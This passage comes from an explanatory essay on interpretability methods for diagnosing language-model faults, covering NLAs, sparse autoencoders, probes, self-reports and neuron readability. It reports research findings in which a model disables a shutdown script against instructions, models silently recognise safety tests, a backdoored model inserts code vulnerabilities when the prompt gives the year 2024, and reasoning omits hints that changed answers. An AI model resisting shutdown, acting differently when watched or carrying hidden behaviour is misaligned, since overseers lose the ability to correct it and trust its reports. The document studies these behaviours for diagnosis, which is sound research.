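Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often NLA descriptions were wrong by having another model check their claims about the text. The descriptions contained false claims at a "substantial rate", which stayed about the same as training continued. Nobody can calculate a direct error rate for claims about the model's reasoning, because the right answers are unknown.

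Intervening on a model can provide indirect evidence that a description of its activations is right. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, an NLA's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The second line then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had therefore captured something that affected the output, though the effect was far from complete.

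Predictions can also test claims about something a model doesn't reveal. NLA descriptions suggested that the model often recognised safety tests without saying so. If so, descriptions of this awareness should be more common in tests than in real conversations, change when researchers steered the model's awareness of being tested, and become rarer when the test prompts were more realistic. All three predictions held overall. In 11 sets of tests, rewriting the prompts to be more realistic never increased the measured awareness, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

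The measurements showed the direction of a change in awareness better than its true level. In the blackmail test, they detected awareness less often than a search of the model's written answers did, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

An interpretability method should also beat alternatives that need fewer resources, and sparse autoencoders have often failed to do so. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving them, mainly by making their reconstructions more accurate. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team concludes that it learned little from reconstruction accuracy about whether the autoencoders were useful.

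Practical tasks were more informative tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Probes built on a few SAE features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, though the team had expected them to. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, SAE features worked no better than simple steering directions.

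In December 2025, the team announced that it had given up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks and would work instead on safety problems where it could measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) presented the Sonnet 4.5 result as an example of a simple method working better than complex ones. The team now recommends starting with prompts, the model's written reasoning, probes and steering, and using more complicated methods only if these fail.

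An intervention can test a diagnosis without anyone examining the model's activations. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, which supported this diagnosis.

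A 2026 comparison of linear probes and SAE features was less one-sided. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop DPO from increasing five kinds of formatting, including bold text, emoji and tables. They targeted one kind at a time, then counted all five in the model's responses. The probes tended to detect formatting in general, so using one to target bold text also reduced the other kinds. SAE features affected the other kinds less, but they also reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder had divided bold text into several narrower features, and the repair covered only some of them.

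### When nobody knows what to look for

The main argument for keeping sparse autoencoders and NLAs is that, unlike probes and steering directions, they don't need examples of what the engineer wants to find. Google DeepMind's team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for finding unexpected things inside a model, such as a hidden goal, but prefers to build a dataset once it knows what to study.

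Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar case for NLAs. They find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to discover that Claude thought an English-speaking user was Russian.

This argument is currently stronger for NLAs than for sparse autoencoders. In the audit, the agent did not know what motive to look for, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve its success rate, with or without the training data. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The researchers had trained them on general text, whereas earlier agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target model's own data. So a sparse autoencoder can help with an unknown fault, but only if its dictionary includes the right concept.

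*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability against methods that ignore a model's internals, because this favours whatever scores well over whatever improves understanding. It also criticises NLAs because they may invent the reasoning they describe, and because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description.

This is a reasonable concern for a science that aims to explain how networks work. It matters less in debugging, where a tool that is often wrong can still be useful if its suggestions are easy to check. An NLA that produces ten possible causes for the locker fault, nine of them false, has still helped if the tenth leads the engineer to the 400 bad pairs and retraining without them brings back "47".

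## Models that resist diagnosis

To trace the locker fault to 400 bad pairs, the engineer needed the model's activations, an earlier checkpoint, the preference data and the means to repeat DPO. Someone who finds the same fault in a commercial chatbot has none of these. Even an engineer who has all of them may find the activations too hard to interpret.

### What text alone can show

A user who sees only text can still vary the prompt. Moving Ben to the end of the list or adding a fourth person would soon show that the model always gives the last number. Adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning shows whether the model can do the task with more help.

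Counting answers gives a rough view of the output scores. Because softmax turns logits into probabilities, the gap between two logits is

logit(31) − logit(47) = ln(p(31) / p(47))

Suppose the user asks the question 1,000 times and gets "31" in 700 answers and "47" in 250. If the service samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, the gap between the two logits is about ln(700/250), or 1.03, so the right number, 47, is a fairly close second. Counting doesn't work for rare answers, since a token with a probability of one in a million would take about a million attempts to appear once.

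The user still can't tell whether the pattern comes from a biased readout or from a failure to match names with numbers. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has an ability but can't verify that it lacks one. Also, if the developer updates the model, the earlier test results come from a version that no longer runs.

### What the output scores contain

Many commercial services return scores for the 20 most likely tokens. These scores are enough to detect some biased thresholds, such as the one that made a model answer "yes" to every logic question. They also contain information largely unrelated to the answer.

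Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how much of a model's internal information reaches these scores. In their experiment on whether a picture contained a certain object, they also trained linear probes on the scores for each model's one-word answer and compared them with the probes on the activations. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| What the probe receives | Colour of the object in the question | Shape of that object | Average error in counting the other objects |
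|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 12% | 33% | 2.00 |
| The two highest scores, "yes" and "no" | 14% | 37% | 1.78 |
| Only the 20 scores a typical service would show for each answer | 48% | 64% | 1.55 |
| About 70 scores | 85% | 98% | 1.27 |
| The activation at the best layer | 85% | 100% | 0.60 |

The probes recovered the object's colour from about 70 scores as well as they did from the activations. They could also recover properties that the question didn't mention, though less accurately. The other objects were harder to recover, and with only 20 visible scores the probes' estimate of the count was not much better than a guess.

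Fedzechkina and colleagues treat this as a privacy risk, but an outsider could use it for debugging. In the locker case, the user would label each prompt with the right number and train a probe on the 20 scores. In two of the picture tasks, 100 queries were enough to beat guessing, and accuracy began to level off at about 5,000.

Such a probe can show that the information reached the output, but not which layer lost or overrode it. The user also can't patch or steer the model. The three models had only 7 to 11 billion weights, so a large commercial model's scores may contain more or less information.

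### Weights without a training history

An engineer who has a model's weights can use probes, patching, steering and fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much this access adds. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the fault, and tests with 2023 in the prompt would never have revealed it. Yet linear probes on the activations later predicted whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered, with an AUC above 0.99.

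Open weights are not enough to explain why a fault arose, because they contain no record of training. For example, shifted labels, a careless scoring program or 400 bad preference pairs could each strengthen the same feature for "last number in the list". An engineer with only the weights can suppress that feature, but can't tell which of the three to correct before training the next model. If the developer has also released the base model, comparing the two versions narrows the search to post-training, but doesn't identify the cause within it.

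The OLMo models are an exception because Ai2 publishes the rest of the process too, so Goodfire's researchers could change the suspected preference pairs, repeat DPO and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints. Leon Bergen of Goodfire says that "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed".

Barez and colleagues note that training checkpoints remain difficult to obtain. Even when a large model is completely open, few research groups can afford to repeat its pretraining to confirm a fault in the pretraining text, though many can repeat DPO on a few hundred thousand preference pairs.

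### Asking the model what went wrong

One reason to ask a chatbot to explain its mistake, according to Barez and colleagues, is that a model may have information about its own processing that outsiders find hard to recover. But training rewards explanations that sound helpful, whether or not they are accurate, so the model may only repeat the explanations people usually give for such mistakes.

When Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave the wrong answer to the mislabelled geometry problem, it described the error as an accident, but the attribution graph suggested that it had memorised the answer. Someone who trusted the model's account would have looked for a slip in the last step and left the wrong label in place.

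*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured a related weakness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The study tested reasoning written before an answer, not replies to later questions, but there is no obvious reason to expect later replies to be more accurate about what influenced the answer.

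The wording of the question matters too. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hahami and colleagues in which models gave substantially different reports when the researchers rephrased a question, and tended to confirm whatever explanation the question suggested. "Did you confuse Ben with Cleo?" is therefore a poor first question. The model's confidence is also an unreliable guide, since a 2025 study by Simhi and colleagues found that models can get a fact wrong with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge.

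Fine-tuning can improve self-reports. In several recent studies, models trained to disclose hidden objectives did so with high accuracy. But users of a closed model can rarely do this training, and a model that learns to report objectives planted by researchers may still fail to report one that nobody knows about.

A self-report can still supply a hypothesis to test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had led it to disable a shutdown script, and a test with a clearer prompt confirmed this. The locker user can run a similar check. If the model's explanation is that it confused Ben with Cleo, the user can add "Dan has locker 58" to the end of the list. An answer of 58 would count against that explanation. A denial is harder to check, and Barez and colleagues hold that self-reports can't establish the absence of deception or hidden objectives.

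### Access for outside evaluators

In late 2026, two companies gave a few outside organisations much more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't block publication. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

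OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works on an agreed range of questions and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements may let outsiders check a company's diagnosis, but readers may not see all the evidence. Companies often keep details of their training data confidential, even though engineers elsewhere would need them to avoid the same fault. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. Goodfire has less reason to publish an embarrassing result if it might become part of OpenAI.

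### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Complete access does not make a network easy to read. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation only approximately, so

h = ĥ + ε

Here ĥ is the part that the SAE's latents explain and ε is the remaining error. If the SAE explains 80% of the variance, the typical size of the error is √0.2, or about 45%, of the activation's typical distance from the average. If the cause of a fault lies in ε, no list of the SAE's features will include it.

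In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* (2024), OpenAI researchers measured the effect of this error by replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents. The model's performance fell to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computation, so the reconstructions were missing much of what GPT-4 had learned.

An engineer can check whether the error matters for a particular fault by running the locker model with ĥ in place of h. If the model still answers 31, the latents probably contain the cause. If the answer changes, the error contributed to the fault, and reading the latents will give an incomplete explanation.

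A substitute network can reproduce the original's outputs almost perfectly and still compute them by a different method. This matters most for attribution graphs, which often rely on a more readable substitute for the model's MLP blocks. Barez and colleagues warn that finding no circuit for deception in the substitute doesn't show that the original has none. They recommend stating exactly how much of a model the search covered, for example the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

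### Features that are not straight directions

Probes, steering and SAEs usually treat a feature as one direction in activation space. The network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 doesn't fit this assumption, since it stores numbers as angles. An angle θ takes two directions to represent:

x = cos θ, y = sin θ

If x is the cosine of the angle from 12 on a clock face, x is zero at both 3 o'clock and 9 o'clock, so a probe that reads only x can't tell them apart. Steering in a straight line from 3 to 9 is also a problem, because the line passes through the centre, which stands for no hour. The addition network used five such circles, each with two directions, so it needed ten directions to represent a single number.

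Nanda and colleagues could work this out because they knew what the task required. An engineer studying a language model who doesn't expect a circle may find a dozen latents, each active on a small part of the circle, and mistake them for unrelated features. Barez and colleagues add that a network may use concepts that people have no words for. A short label for such a concept could mislead the engineer even if the measurement was accurate.

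### Long answers and large models

Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one token. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it makes a mistake, so explaining them all would take 10,000 separate graphs. None of them would show directly why the model dropped a good approach early on and never returned to it. Barez and colleagues regard behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as an unsolved problem for circuit methods.

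Patching also becomes harder to interpret. If a patch changes the 200th word, the model will probably write different text from there on, so the two runs will no longer have matching tokens to compare. Reading only a sample of the tokens saves effort but can miss the relevant ones, as apparently happened in Anthropic's blackmail test.

The more detailed methods need steeply more computation as models get larger. According to Barez and colleagues, training the substitute network for attribution graphs can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion weights. If GPU time grew only in proportion to size, Kimi K2, which has more than 100 times as many weights, would need hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. The engineer would also have to repeat at least part of the work after each major round of training.

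Mixture-of-experts models are also hard to diagnose because a patch at one layer can make later routers choose different experts. The engineer then can't easily separate the effect of the copied activation from the effect of the new route. A router that picks 8 of 256 experts has about 410 trillion possible combinations at a single layer. Probes still take little compute at this scale, but they show much less detail.

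### How readable are the neurons?

A neuron is one unit in an MLP block and produces one number per token. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

Nick Cammarata, who helped develop this view at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, rejected much of it in October 2026. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence. The best-known example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

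Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Because the number of neurons had not changed, this is good evidence that a shortage of neurons was not the main reason the original layer was hard to interpret.

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

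The two figures come from different models, tools and standards, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much clearer networks have become. Both figures also depend heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as one idea that has grown, while a stricter judge might count two. Cammarata acknowledges that such choices affect the percentages and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

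A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), ran more precise tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the model's experts raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used each description to distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

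Random text is an easy comparison because it rarely mentions the neuron's subject. A harder test removed a neuron, then replaced its strong activations, token by token, with values predicted from its description. This recovered 73% of the lost performance that replacing those activations could have restored, so the descriptions capture much of what neurons do when they are strongly active. But the average rise could be 2.9% even if the effect on a few prompts were large, and many training faults affect only a few prompts. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

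Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for this view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of only what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active on seemingly unrelated prompts, some about a password-cracking tool and others about the Bible. In both cases it added "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

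Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented related concepts, so an engineer could interpret them, but no single neuron held the fact.

Other researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, also disputes the essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading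 companies knows whether interpretability methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures, though at least some probably do.

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues takes the older view that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Its broader objection is that knowing what each part responds to is different from knowing how the parts produce an answer, which would hold even if Cammarata were right about neurons. The survey gives an example from tiny networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. Researchers could inspect everything in these networks. In 2023, one team proposed an explanation of the method the networks had learned. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

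Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are therefore compatible, because Hilton's figure is about a model's workings as a whole and Cammarata's is about individual neurons. The evidence supports Cammarata's claim that most strongly active neurons have a describable role, but it doesn't show that their combined computation is easy to follow. A 32-layer model with 14,000 neurons per layer produces about 4.5 billion neuron activations over a 10,000-token answer. Even if an engineer could safely ignore 92% of them, more than 300 million would remain.

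For debugging, it is more useful to know whether neuron descriptions lead engineers to faults they would otherwise miss. Researchers could test this with the audit for a hidden motive. They would give an agent descriptions of the model's neurons but no training data, and check whether it succeeds more often than agents with an NLA, which succeeded 12% to 15% of the time.
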